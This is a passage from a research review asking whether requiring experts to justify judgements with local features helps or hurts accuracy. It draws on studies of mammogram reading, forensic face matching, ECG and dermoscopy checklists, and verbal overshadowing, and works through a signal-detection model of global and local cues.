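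The gains also don't show that local features make better reasons than global ones. The radiologists in the 1988 study had to judge whether an already evident abnormality was malignant, not find it, so an overall impression of the breast may have helped little. The lists were also not purely local. *Increasing the Accuracy of Mammogram Interpretation* (Swets, 1997) describes a later version with separate forms for masses, two kinds of calcification, distorted tissue and asymmetric tissue. Asymmetry between the breasts is a global feature, and so, in a sense, is change since the previous mammogram, which that version also covered. A radiologist can rate a global feature on a ten-point scale as easily as a local one, provided it has a name.

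Swets hoped that the checklist would prevent "satisfaction of search", in which a reader notices a few striking features and stops looking. He expected it to take extra time and suggested that radiologists might use it only for difficult cases. His project added a program that turned the radiologist's ratings into a prose report, so that a rating of 4 out of 10 might become "a small portion" of the margin. The program based the written justification on features the radiologist had already rated, so the radiologist didn't have to think of any afterwards.

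### Comparing faces part by part

The Royal Society's *Face Identification by Forensic Experts* reports that forensic facial examiners, who compare faces for the police, learn to compare individual features, which suits the written reports that courts need. This approach is surprising because the classic evidence that attention to parts does harm comes from face recognition. Unlike an eyewitness, however, an examiner has both faces on the screen and may spend hours or days on one comparison.

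Towler, White and Kemp (2017) had some participants rate the similarity of 11 facial features, from 1 to 5, before deciding whether two photographs of unfamiliar faces showed the same person. Novices who did this were more accurate than novices who decided without rating features. In a second experiment, rating features also helped more than rating the faces' apparent personality or the quality of the images, so the benefit didn't come only from looking longer or trying harder.

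But Megreya (2018) points out that the ratings helped only with pairs that showed the same person. They did not improve accuracy on pairs of different people and may have slightly reduced it. Part of the effect could therefore be that participants became more willing to answer "same", which would raise the hit rate without raising d′ by as much.

Facial examiners got 89% right on the same task, compared with 78% for novices. Their similarity ratings also predicted the right answer much better than novices' ratings did. The examiners' ratings of ears and of facial marks, such as scars and freckles, were the most informative, and they said they found these features the most useful. Novices said they relied more on the eyes and the shape of the face.

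Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, then taught the examiners' preferences to novices. In about six minutes of training, they told people to compare faces part by part instead of as a whole. One group learned to rely on ears and facial marks. Another group received the same general advice but learned to rely on face shape and the mouth, which the examiners had rated least informative. A control group read about resolving conflicts. One experiment had 60 students, and another had 121 online participants.

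| Training | Students' AUC, before and after | Online group's correct answers, before and after | Online trainees who thought it had helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears and facial marks | .83, .88 | 81%, 86% | 91% |
| Face shape and mouth | .82, .83 | 81%, 74% | 86% |
| Resolving conflicts | .87, .85 | 79%, 76% | 31% |

The online group's results in the table come from good-quality photographs. When each pair had one good and one poor photograph, the three kinds of training did not differ reliably overall, presumably because ears and freckles were harder to see. On the good photographs, the training in ears and marks improved people's ability to tell faces apart, and did not just shift their answers towards "same" or "different". Towler and colleagues estimate that this training gave novices about half of the examiners' advantage.

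Both groups that learned about faces were told to break the face into parts, but only one improved. So attention to parts did not by itself help or harm accuracy, and the choice of parts mattered most. The trainees could not tell whether their training had helped. Those whose accuracy on good photographs fell by seven points were nearly as confident in their training as those whose accuracy rose by five.

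Professional courses may fail for the same reason. In an earlier evaluation of four courses, training for an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, although 93% of trainees believed it had. Only a three-day course produced gains, which were small and inconsistent. Towler and colleagues suggest that the courses teach people to compare features without telling them which to prioritize.

Other evidence on ears and marks is mixed. *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* (Carragher, Towler and colleagues, 2022) found that less than two minutes of the same training improved the matching of masked faces by about 5%. But Megreya and Bindemann (2018) had found that telling people to attend to the ears made them worse at both kinds of pair, while attention to the eyebrows helped them recognise pairs that showed the same person. The two studies led by Towler also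 differ, since rating all the features helped with pairs of the same person, whereas training in ears and marks helped only with pairs of different people. "Comparing faces feature by feature" evidently covers several methods that work in different ways.

It is also uncertain how much of the examiners' skill comes from the method. Claydon, Fysh and colleagues (2022), in *Facial comparison behaviour of forensic facial examiners*, tracked the eye movements of five examiners, eight fingerprint analysts and 30 students. When everyone had the same limited time, the examiners averaged 80% correct, the analysts 64% and the students 65%. They conclude that the examiners did not consistently outperform the others, since none of the five was significantly better than the students. But that is a hard test to pass with so few people, and the difference in average d′ was sizeable, at 1.57 for the examiners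 and 0.81 for the students.

The examiners distributed their gaze over the features of the face much as everyone else did. They differed from the students mainly by looking more systematically, moving more steadily from the top of the face to the bottom. In a final experiment, everyone worked through a list of 12 features before each decision, and the groups again looked at the faces similarly. If examiners do get more information from ears and scars than other people do, it may be because they judge those features better rather than because they look at them more.

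### Checklists for diagnosis

Doctors can also use a checklist after reaching a judgement, when it is less likely to disturb how they reached it. Sibbald and colleagues (2013) tested this with 15 experts who read electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. The experts made fewer errors when they checked their readings against a list than when they checked them without one. This is some of the most direct support for the view, because the participants were experts, no program weighed the features for them, and the comparison group also took a second look. When the list is used may matter, since in the experiment by Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman in which feature lists made experienced clinicians less accurate, the clinicians read the list before seeing the patient's photograph.

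Newer trials have been less encouraging. Staal and colleagues (2022) asked 42 trainee general practitioners to read electrocardiograms without a checklist, and again a week later with one. Some used a checklist of things to look for in the trace, and others used one that prompted them to reflect on their reasoning. Neither checklist significantly changed their accuracy, although the trainees became better at judging when they were right.

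Kämmer and colleagues (2021) gave 90 medical students six simulated patients to diagnose, and gave some students a list of 17 possible diagnoses. Students were right 75% of the time when the list included the correct diagnosis and 43% of the time when it did not. Students with no list were right 49% of the time, and the difference between 43% and 49% could be due to chance. The list contained diagnoses rather than features, but the results suggest that much of a checklist's value depends on what it includes.

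### Lists of features already known to work

The main objection to all of this work is that it shows the benefit of knowing which features to use, but not whether having to give reasons helps. Getty and his colleagues kept the features that had separated cancers from harmless lesions in cases with known outcomes. Towler and colleagues taught people to use ears and facial marks because examiners' ratings of them had predicted the right answer. An expert who has to justify a decision in court or in a hospital usually has no such list and names whatever seems important, which could be a misleading feature. The online trainees who learned to rely on the mouth and face shape became less accurate and didn't notice.

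A defender can reply that the remedy is to build the feature lists. The mammography checklist began with radiologists' hunches about which features matter, and statistical analysis eliminated most of those features. Any profession could do the same if it had a few hundred cases with known answers. Such cases are available for breast cancer because tissue tests usually show whether a patient has it. They would be much harder to get in lie detection, where, as Swets, Dawes and Monahan note, even confessions may be false.

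The 2017 face experiments are a better reply, because their list of 11 features had not been selected in this way. It included the mouth and the shape of the face, and researchers later used these rating studies to work out which features were informative. Novices who rated all 11 still became more accurate, at least with pairs of the same person. A long list includes useful features along with useless ones and lets people decide what to make of them. That is safer than telling people to rely on two badly chosen features or asking for the single detail that decided the case.

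Even so, most of the people who improved in these experiments had plenty of room to do so. The training in ears and marks seems to have helped the weakest students most, and the mammography aids brought general radiologists up to the level of specialists. A novice loses little by rating features, because the overall impression that the ratings replace was not very accurate. An expert may lose more, depending on how much of the expert's accuracy comes from an overall impression that no list of features would capture.

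## Whether experts rely on global features

Asking experts for local reasons can make them less accurate only if they were using global features that carry information the local ones lack. A radiologist who already bases a decision on a spot does not become less accurate by pointing it out. Mammograms are good for testing whether experts use global features, because experimenters can prevent radiologists from searching for spots by showing an image for half a second or less. The gist signal is the information radiologists can still get from the image in that time.

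### Two accounts of the first glance

In 1975, Kundel and Nodine showed experienced radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, the radiologists noticed more than 70% of abnormalities, with a d′ of about 1, compared with about 2.5 when they had unlimited time. Kundel and Nodine concluded that a radiologist first takes in the whole image, compares it with a mental picture of normal anatomy and notices roughly where the two differ, then looks there to check. On this account, a radiologist who starts from the whole image still ends up with a local feature to report.

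Eye-tracking data give this account some support. In *Using Gaze-tracking Data and Mixture Distribution Analysis to Support a Holistic Model*, Kundel, Nodine and colleagues analysed 400 recordings of people reading mammograms at three institutions. About 57% of the cancers had a 95% chance of drawing the reader's eyes within the first second, and the rest took up to 15 seconds. Kundel and colleagues suggest that experts switch from scanning the image until they find something to detecting it first and scanning afterwards. But according to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, attention can move faster than the eyes, so readers may already have found the cancer by shifting their attention before they look at it. Looking at the cancer quickly therefore doesn't prove that the reader took in the whole image at once.

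Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and their colleagues have a different account, in which a radiologist can sense that something is wrong without knowing where. They start from a theory that ordinary vision has two pathways. The selective pathway needs attention and recognises one or a few objects at a time. The non-selective pathway quickly takes in statistics of the whole scene, such as the average size or orientation of the things in it, and lets the viewer tell a city from a forest before recognising any building or tree. In a mammogram, it would produce a sense of abnormality that leads the radiologist to search more thoroughly, but without knowing where to start.

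If Kundel and Nodine are right, the first glance leads a radiologist to something they can circle when they have to justify a verdict. Under Evans and Wolfe's account, part of the evidence has no specific location, so any spot the radiologist circles will leave it out.

### A signal with no lesion to point to

Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues (2013), in *The Gist of the Abnormal*, found that radiologists could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones with a d′ of about 0.7 after viewing them for a quarter of a second and about 1 after two seconds. People without medical training performed at chance. When the radiologists saw a mammogram for half a second and then had to click on the abnormality on a blank outline of the breasts, their clicks were no better than random.

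Evans, Haygood and colleagues ran four experiments with 49 breast radiologists for *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. In one, 14 radiologists saw mammograms of both of a woman's breasts for half a second and detected abnormality with a d′ of 1.14. When they clicked where they thought the abnormality was, 21% of their clicks landed in the right region. That region covered 18% of the breast on average, so random clicks would have done about as well.

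A second group of 15 radiologists saw one breast at a time. They distinguished breasts with a visible abnormality from normal ones with a d′ of 1.16. Most surprisingly, they also distinguished the opposite breasts of women with cancer from the breasts of healthy women, although the images of the opposite breasts showed no lesion that could have produced this signal. The signal was weak, with a d′ of 0.59, which corresponds to about 62% correct for an unbiased observer.

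In another experiment, radiologists saw only a small square of breast tissue, about an eighth of the breast. When the square contained the lesion, d′ was 1.47. When it came from elsewhere in the same breast, d′ was 0.33, and when it came from the opposite breast, 0.40. If eight squares without the lesion each gave independent evidence, their combined d′ would be √8 times as large, or between 0.9 and 1.1, which is close to what the radiologists achieved with whole breasts. So the signal could be a faint difference in texture throughout the tissue, in which case a radiologist asked to circle it would have to circle the entire breast and probably the other one too.

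Radiologists can detect the signal without comparing the two breasts, a comparison some computer models rely on. When Evans and colleagues paired breasts from different women, so that asymmetry was no longer a useful clue, d′ fell to 0.66 but stayed above chance. The signal is mostly in fine detail rather than blurry overall shape. Radiologists did almost as well with images that contained only fine detail (0.97) as with intact ones (1.06), and much worse with only coarse structure (0.26).

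Women with dense breasts have a higher risk of cancer, so the radiologists could instead have been judging density, the proportion of the breast that looks white on a mammogram. Two other radiologists rated the density of the same images, and their ratings alone would have separated the opposite breasts from normal ones about as well as the first group did from a glimpse. But the density ratings were almost uncorrelated with the abnormality ratings (r = 0.06 for single breasts), which is evidence against density being the clue. However, the two density raters agreed only modestly with each other (r = 0.36 for single breasts), and such noisy ratings would make any real correlation look smaller, which weakens this evidence.

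Measuring texture by computer provides better evidence. Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression*, collected ratings from 13 readers of 4,191 mammograms seen for half a second, and averaged them. They calculated 130 measures of texture and brightness over each whole breast. A program using only these measures distinguished the highest-rated quarter of images from the lowest-rated quarter with an AUC of 0.79. It did best on images without an obvious cancer (0.82 for normal breasts) and worst on images of cancers (0.69). Texture therefore seems to influence the first impression most when there is no lesion, while a visible lesion contributes something that whole-breast measures don't capture.

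Some researchers hope that the signal could give early warning of cancer. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) tested 23 radiologists on earlier mammograms of women who later developed the disease, and reported that the radiologists could detect it before any overt sign appeared. Siviengphanom and colleagues give less encouraging counts. The top quarter of ratings included 12% of the 755 earlier mammograms with no visible sign of the later cancer, and 11% of the 1,409 normal mammograms.

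People can learn to see the signal without anyone describing it to them. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (2023), Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans trained 15 novices over nine sessions, telling them only which category each mammogram belonged to. Twelve improved on every type of mammogram, including those without a visible lesion. Hegdé and Bart's volunteers learned to classify digital embryos in much the same way.

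### Whether the radiologists knew where to look

In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018) doubted that radiologists had detected lesions without any idea of their location. They pointed out that a result no better than chance isn't evidence that the clicks contained no information. They asked 12 experienced readers to look at 160 mammograms, each of a single breast. Half of the images contained one mass. Half showed dense breasts, where a mass is hard to see, and half showed fatty breasts, where it stands out. Each image appeared for either 250 or 1,000 milliseconds, after which the readers said whether there was a mass and clicked on its exact position.

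| Breast and viewing time | Detection (d′) | Reported the mass and clicked inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatty, 250 ms | 2.39 | 34.6% |
| Fatty, 1,000 ms | 2.31 | 55.0% |
| Dense, 250 ms | 0.44 | 10.8% |
| Dense, 1,000 ms | 0.82 | 23.8% |

A random click would have landed inside the mass 4.4% of the time, so the readers beat chance in every condition. The percentages appear to be shares of all the images with a mass, in which case the readers did even better on the masses they had detected. Images of dense breasts are the fairest comparison with the earlier experiments, which also used subtle abnormalities. Even for those images, there was strong statistical evidence that the readers knew something about the location after a quarter of a second.

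Carrigan and colleagues then found that many of the clicks that missed were just outside the edge of the mass, as expected when readers had to remember a position while answering another question. Others clustered on a harmless feature that looked suspicious, such as a lymph node. In those cases the reader was right that the image contained a mass but had probably seen that feature rather than the mass. When Carrigan and colleagues accepted any click within 27 mm of the mass, accuracy for dense breasts at 250 milliseconds rose from 10.8% to 20.4%. Accepting near misses also raised the chance level to 9.1%.

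Lucky guesses explain many of the remaining cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader who can sense a mass only by seeing where it is views 20 images that each contain one. The reader sees the mass in 8 images and guesses on the other 12, saying "mass" a quarter of the time, which adds 3 correct answers. Nearly all the clicks that follow these guesses will be in the wrong place, so the reader will seem to have detected three masses without locating them. For dense breasts, Carrigan and colleagues found no more detections without a correct location than such guessing would produce. For fatty breasts there may have been a few more, but too few to analyse.

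This is good evidence that radiologists don't often detect a definite mass without knowing roughly where it is. It explains less about the other findings, because the opposite breast and the squares of healthy tissue contained no mass to locate, as Carrigan and colleagues acknowledge. They used only images with a single clear mass, whereas Evans and colleagues included architectural distortions, in which the tissue looks pulled out of shape without a distinct lump. Carrigan and colleagues also suggest that their readers did better because they were more experienced, but the difference seems small, at an average of 22 years versus 19 for the radiologists who saw single breasts in the earlier work.

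Both accounts are probably partly right. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, a later study from Carrigan's group, task-irrelevant lung nodules drew radiologists' attention to their position within 200 milliseconds, but not that of untrained people. This is the guidance Kundel and Nodine proposed. *Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception* used a statistical model to separate global from local evidence in mammogram reading, and found that after half a second experienced readers were better than inexperienced ones at picking up global evidence.

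### Whether ordinary reading uses the signal

Radiologists at work look at a case for longer than half a second, and the warning depends on what goes into their final decision. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021) asked 19 radiologists to judge the same 60 cases twice. They first saw each case for half a second and rated it from 0 to 100. Later, without knowing that the cases were the same, they read them in the normal way and rated them from 1 (no significant abnormality) to 5 (malignant).

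The average AUC was 0.77 for the glimpses and 0.90 for the normal readings. Among the 19 cancers, the correlation between a radiologist's two ratings was 0.012, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.12, so the first impression seems to have had no influence on how suspicious the radiologists later found a cancer. Among the 41 normal cases, the correlation was 0.238, which is weak but statistically significant, so the first impression may sometimes contribute to a false alarm.

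The radiologists who did well at a glance did not reliably do well in normal reading. The correlation between the two AUCs was 0.18, and with 19 people that could easily be chance.

Gandomkar and colleagues multiplied each radiologist's two ratings together. This raised the AUC by about 3% on average, to roughly 0.92, and lowered it for only two of the 19 radiologists. The ratings' separate AUCs of 0.90 and 0.77 correspond to d′ values of about 1.77 and 1.05. If the two ratings were independent evidence and were weighted optimally, the combined d′ would be √(1.77² + 1.05²), or 2.06, which gives an AUC of about 0.93. The actual result was close to that, as one would expect if the normal readings had made little use of what the glimpses revealed.

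The gain may have other causes. Combining two readings usually improves accuracy because some of the random error cancels out, and the study did not test whether a second normal reading would have helped as much. The normal readings also used only a five-point scale, and a finer one might have captured distinctions that the radiologists had already made. Finally, all the cancers had been missed by one of the two original screening readers, and the final rating may be least related to the first impression in cases that are hard to read in the normal way.

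A second experiment avoided the first two problems by combining radiologists' ratings from half-second glimpses with the output of a neural network. The network examines a mammogram patch by patch, and its decisions depended mainly on local signs of cancer. On 80 new cases, the network had an AUC of 0.79, the ratings averaged over 53 radiologists had an AUC of 0.76, and the two together reached 0.88. Ratings from a single radiologist helped less, and improved the network's AUC for only 34 of the 53. This supports the idea that a glimpse provides information that a search for local signs misses, although there were only 20 cancers.

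These results show that radiologists can report global information when an experimenter gives them nothing else to go on, but the correlation for cancers suggests that they mostly don't use it in their ordinary decisions. A radiologist who doesn't use this signal can't lose accuracy by having to point to a spot instead, and the spot may well be the true reason for the decision. In that case, radiologists are missing an opportunity to use the signal, and the warning applies to them less than it first seems to.

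But a glimpse doesn't capture every global feature. Radiologists also compare the two breasts and look for changes since the last mammogram, and the mammography checklist had places for both. They may also use the first impression to find a lesion and then judge the lesion by its own features, as Kundel and Nodine proposed. The final rating would then depend on the lesion and might correlate only weakly with the first impression, even though that impression helped the radiologist find the lesion faster. Asking for local reasons would do no harm in that case, unless it changed how the radiologist searched.

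Some indirect evidence also suggests that texture affects ordinary decisions. *A Machine Learning Model Based on Global Mammographic Radiomic Features* (2024) reports that whole-image texture measures can predict which normal mammograms trainee radiologists find most difficult. Perhaps some healthy breasts have a texture that looks abnormal, which would fit the weak correlation that Gandomkar and colleagues found for normal cases. Alternatively, some textures may simply make a breast harder to search.

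### How far radiologists can trust a first impression

Radiologists might be right to ignore their first impression of a mammogram, because it is often different when they see the same image again. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) had 39 readers rate 160 mammograms after half-second glimpses, then repeat the task about seven weeks later. They compared each reader's two sets of ratings using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the sets are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The median reader scored 0.52. Only 13 readers reached 0.6, a common minimum for research, and none reached 0.9, which counts as excellent. Agreement between different readers was lower, at 0.31.

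Yet the readers' overall accuracy hardly changed. Their average AUC for telling cancers from normal cases was 0.73 the first time and 0.72 the second, and readers who did well once tended to do well again. When Gandomkar and colleagues averaged all 39 readers' ratings for each image, agreement between the two sessions rose to 0.96. The images therefore contain a stable signal, but individual readers detect it in different images each time.

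A strong first impression is still worth acting on. Among the 20 images that a reader rated most abnormal, an average of 11 showed a cancer and 2 were normal. (The others were earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer.) A weak impression is not reassuring, because the 20 lowest-rated images contained an average of 5 cancers and 4 normal cases, close to the 5 of each expected from picking 20 images at random.

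This unreliability makes the near-zero correlation for cancers harder to interpret. A rating's correlation with any other measure is limited to the square root of its reliability, which is 0.72 for a reliability of 0.52. That much noise would not reduce a strong correlation to 0.012. But the reliability figure comes from a mixture of cancers and other cases, which differ widely from one another. Ratings of cancers alone could be less reliable, and noise would then weaken the correlation more.

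Looking for longer doesn't seem to make the signal much stronger. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) compared 16 radiologists who saw each mammogram for half a second with 11 who had no time limit but were supposed to report a first impression and not search for lesions. The second group took about five and a half seconds per image. Their d′ was higher, but their AUC was not significantly higher, so they had no consistent advantage. Novices were at chance with or without a time limit.

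The comparison is rough. The radiologists with unlimited time saw one breast and the others saw two, which may have hidden some benefit of the extra time. Raat and colleagues also found that the earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer happened to be less dense than the normal ones, which probably made the signal in them look weaker than it is. The experiment still suggests that the large improvement from a glimpse to a normal reading comes mainly from searching the image, which is how a radiologist finds local features to name.

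### Faces and fingerprints

Faces are the standard example of things people recognise as wholes, and the global impression seems steadier for them. Gandomkar and colleagues note that people differ in how well they process faces as wholes, and that each person's performance was consistent across sessions in earlier research. Fallshore and Schooler's experiments suggest that ordinary people use the global impression when they recognise faces of a familiar kind.

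Professional facial examiners compare faces part by part, so a feature they cite, such as a scar, may be more likely to have influenced their decision than a feature an eyewitness mentions, such as a nose.

Fingerprint analysts compare complicated patterns for a living, but those Claydon and colleagues tested were no better than students at matching faces. So what analysts have learned to see in a print, whether in the whole or in its parts, is probably specific to prints.

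## What decides whether explaining helps or harms

Novices matched faces better when they rated the features one by one, but experienced clinicians diagnosed photographs less accurately after reading a full list of features. These results are compatible if the effect depends on how much weight people already give to local details and how much more the task leads them to give.

### Where the gain turns into a loss

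Take the earlier example again, with a global cue worth a d′ of 2, a local cue worth 1, and independent, equal noise. If the local cue gets a share w of the weight and the global cue gets the rest, the formula becomes

d′ = (w + 2(1 − w)) / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

When both categories are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the share of correct answers is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

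| Weight on the local cue | d′, independent cues | Correct, independent cues | Correct, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global cue alone) | 2.00 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1/3 | 2.24 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| 4/7 | 2.00 | 84.1% | 79.4% |
| 0.8 | 1.46 | 76.7% | 74.4% |
| 1 (local cue alone) | 1.00 | 69.1% | 69.1% |

If the cues are independent, an expert who has neglected the local cue gains 2.7 percentage points of accuracy by giving it a third of the weight. Accuracy falls as the weight rises further, and above 4/7 it is lower than if the expert had ignored the local cue.

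The break-even point is lower for an expert who already uses some local evidence. Someone who starts with a weight of 0.2 is right 86.2% of the time, and becomes less accurate than that once the weight passes about 0.45. If an expert already uses the best weight, any increase makes them less accurate.

The cues may also mislead the expert about the same cases. A healthy breast with unusual tissue might look abnormal as a whole and also contain a suspicious-looking knot. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula gains a term, 2ρw(1 − w), under the square root, and the best weight on the local cue becomes (1 − 2ρ)/(3 − 3ρ). At a correlation of 0.25, the best weight falls to 0.22 and the break-even point to 0.40. At 0.5, the best weight is zero, and any positive weight lowers accuracy. The local cue helps more if the errors tend to go in opposite directions. At a correlation of −0.25,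 its best weight is 0.4 and accuracy reaches 89.7%.

All of this assumes that the expert adds up the two cues and that explaining changes only their weights. But a radiologist who has to describe a spot may look at it more carefully, which would improve the local cue. If the local cue's d′ rose from 1 to 1.5, an expert who gave it a weight of 0.8 would be right 83.4% of the time instead of 76.7%, almost as often as with the global cue alone. Looking more closely could account for part of the gains from checklists.

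*Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999) gives an idea of how much writing reasons shifts the weight people put on different features. In the second experiment, 128 people rated how well stories matched on a scale of 1 to 5. Among those who gave no reasons, a shared plot raised ratings by about 1.3 points, and shared characters or objects raised them by about 0.3. Among those who first spent three minutes writing reasons, the increases were 1.02 and 0.54. The drop in the effect of plot was statistically significant, but the rise in the effect of characters and objects was not. Neither change was significant in the first experiment, which had 72 people.

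The share of the combined weight given to characters and objects therefore rose from about a fifth to about a third. A shift of that size would be harmless in the two-cue example, but it did harm here because shared characters are not evidence that two stories are analogous. The written reasons may explain why people gave the plot less weight. They compared single events about five times as often as whole plots, and when they mentioned the plots, about four fifths of their remarks were too vague to show what the stories had in common.

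### Whether the expert has words for what matters

In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (Melcher and Schooler, 1996), 107 people tasted a red wine, spent four minutes describing it or doing a crossword, and then tried to recognise it among four wines. Describing the wine worsened recognition only for regular drinkers with little or no training, who drank red wine about seven times a month but knew few terms for it. It made almost no difference to the 25 experts, most of whom had worked in the wine trade. People who rarely drank red wine did somewhat better after describing it, though that could be chance.

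Describing the wine also changed who recognised it well. Among those who did the crossword, frequent drinkers did better (r = .40). Among those who described the wine, how often they drank made no difference, but those who scored higher on a short wine quiz did better (r = .39). This fits the idea that describing a wine makes people rely more on what they can say about it and less on what they can taste.

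The study had only about a dozen experts in each condition, so it can't rule out a small harm to them. The harm to regular drinkers also disappeared when they repeated the task with another wine.

People who take wine courses may differ from other drinkers in ways unrelated to vocabulary, so the same two psychologists later trained students themselves, using mushrooms. Some students learned to sort photographs by trial and error, much as Hegdé and Bart's volunteers did with embryos. Others watched a 35-minute lecture on the parts of a mushroom and their names. All the students then studied a new mushroom for ten seconds, either described it or did an unrelated writing task, and looked for the same kind among six photographs.

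After the sorting training, 27% of the students who described the mushroom found it, compared with 42% of those who did not. The published analysis reports this difference as highly significant, although a gap of that size with 143 students would normally be borderline. Students with no training did no worse when they described the mushroom. The lecture did not clearly prevent the harm in this first experiment, since 37% of describers found the mushroom, compared with 47% of the others. When the experiment was repeated with students who had to hand in notes on the lecture, the result reversed. This time 54% of describers found the mushroom, compared with 33% of the others, and the difference was again borderline.

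There is reasonable evidence that people who learn to see a difference without learning words for it are vulnerable to harm from explaining, and weaker evidence that learning the words protects them. *Whom do words hurt?* (Ryan and Schooler, 1998), a study of faces, found the most harm among people with high perceptual ability and low verbal ability. The study used school or college grades as a crude measure of verbal ability.

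Radiologists write reports every day, so they may be more like the wine professionals than the regular drinkers. But an expert can have many words for some features and almost none for others. A radiologist may be able to describe the edge of a mass in detail but have no good term for the faint texture that distinguishes a cancer patient's healthy breast from other healthy breasts. Skill at describing edges would not help the radiologist include that texture among the reasons for a decision.

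### Whether the task suits reasoning

The effect of asking for reasons can depend on the task. In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) classed one task as intuitive and another as analytic. Thinking about their reasons before deciding made people less accurate on the intuitive task and more accurate on the analytic one. This result is hard to apply to radiologists, because they may recognise one abnormality at a glance and work out the next from its shape, edge and history.

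In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) made the two tasks as alike as possible. People learned to estimate how poisonous pictured bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. In one experiment, with 144 people, the features multiplied one another's effects, and people tend to handle such tasks by remembering similar examples. In the other, with 110 people, the features' effects added up, which suits a rule. Hoffmann and colleagues expected giving reasons to push people towards rules, making them worse at the first task and better at the second.

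The statistical analysis favoured no effect of giving reasons on accuracy in either task. On new bugs in the multiplying task, the typical error was 6.2 points on a 50-point scale for people who had given reasons and 5.5 for people who had not. In the adding task, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. Giving reasons also didn't change how people made their estimates. In the multiplying task, about half of those who gave reasons still relied on remembered examples. The only change was that people became slightly less confident just after explaining themselves.

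This is better evidence than a null result from a small study, but it does not rule out the harm that Hegdé and Bart had in mind. People had to give reasons on only 20 of the 250 training trials, and always after making their estimate. Every feature was a visible part with an obvious name. The multiplying task made it hard to state how the features combined, but it had no separate, nameless cue that people might neglect when giving reasons.

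Earlier experiments did find such effects. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, DeCaro and colleagues found in 2011 that filming people while they learned made them worse at categories that depend on combining several features, but not at categories with a simple rule. Also in 2011, De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga found that people who expected to explain their method did better on adding tasks than people who expected to answer for their results. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that expecting to answer for results may have made people worse, so this comparison can't show that explaining helps.

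### Whether the list has the right weights

Skin specialists use both overall judgement and scored lists of features, so the two can be compared directly. They examine moles through a dermoscope, a lighted magnifier. In pattern analysis, they consider the overall pattern together with local features and decide without adding up points. A scored list gives each sign a fixed value. *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* describes one such list, the seven-point checklist. It gives 2 points for each of three major signs, such as a blue-whitish veil, and 1 point for each of four minor signs, such as irregular streaks. A total of 3 or more suggests melanoma.

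*Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* (Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues, 2003) reports an internet consensus exercise in which 40 experienced specialists judged the same 108 lesions by pattern analysis and by three lists. With pattern analysis, they correctly identified 83.7% of the melanomas and 83.4% of the benign moles. With the lists, they identified about as many melanomas but 12 to 13 percentage points fewer of the benign moles. Their d′ was roughly 1.95 with pattern analysis and 1.5 with the lists, so the lists made them worse at telling melanomas from benign moles, not just more cautious.

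The choice of local features can't explain the whole loss, because the seven-point checklist uses the same features as pattern analysis. The points it assigns to them seem a better explanation. An atypical pattern of blood vessels scores 2 points, but it was rare in these lesions and had no significant association with melanoma. The blue-whitish veil also scores 2 and multiplied the odds of melanoma by 2.9, while irregular streaks score only 1 and multiplied them by 6.1. The signs often occur together, so these odds don't directly give the ideal points, but mismatches this large probably do some harm. The program in the mammography studies took its weights from cases with known diagnoses, which may be why it did so much better.

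The sign most strongly associated with melanoma was a global one, an asymmetrical pattern across the whole lesion. The specialists reported it in 98% of their ratings of melanomas and 51% of their ratings of benign moles, a d′ of about 2.0. The strongest local sign, an atypical pigment network, has a d′ of about 1.35. These values are fairly close to the invented ones in the two-cue example, though a hit rate so near 100% makes the first imprecise. Someone who already suspects melanoma may also be more likely to call a lesion asymmetrical. Having the sign on a list is not enough to match pattern analysis, since one of the lists, the Menzies method, includes it and still did worse.

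The specialists also agreed more about the diagnosis than about most of the local features. Argenziano and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees. Kappa was 0.55 for the diagnosis by pattern analysis, but only 0.21 for blotches, 0.30 for streaks and 0.32 for the blue-whitish veil. Two experts who reach the same diagnosis may therefore give different local reasons for it.

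Pattern analysis may have had an advantage from habit, since 21 of the 40 specialists already preferred it, while 16 preferred one of the lists. Less experienced doctors may need the lists more. *New Trends in Dermoscopy to Minimize the Risk of Missing Melanoma* reports that scoring methods have made clinicians more accurate and that simplified versions were meant for people with less experience.

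How well a list works also depends on the cases. *Dermoscopy of Small Diameter Melanomas with the Diagnostic Feasibility of Selected Algorithms* found that a revised seven-point checklist caught 98% of melanomas wider than 5 mm but only 60% of smaller ones. It also cites a comparison by Dika and colleagues, in which a modified pattern analysis caught 64% of thin melanomas of the leg, the seven-point checklist 62%, the Menzies method 57% and a list called the ABCD rule 43%. Pattern analysis again caught the most, but only by two percentage points. Those figures cover only melanomas, so a method could have scored well just by calling more lesions dangerous.

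### When the expert learns that reasons are due

Although the reasons an expert writes after committing to a decision can't change it, expecting to write them can. Hegdé and Bart's experts soon knew they would have to explain every answer, so they might have looked for something to say while they were still deciding.

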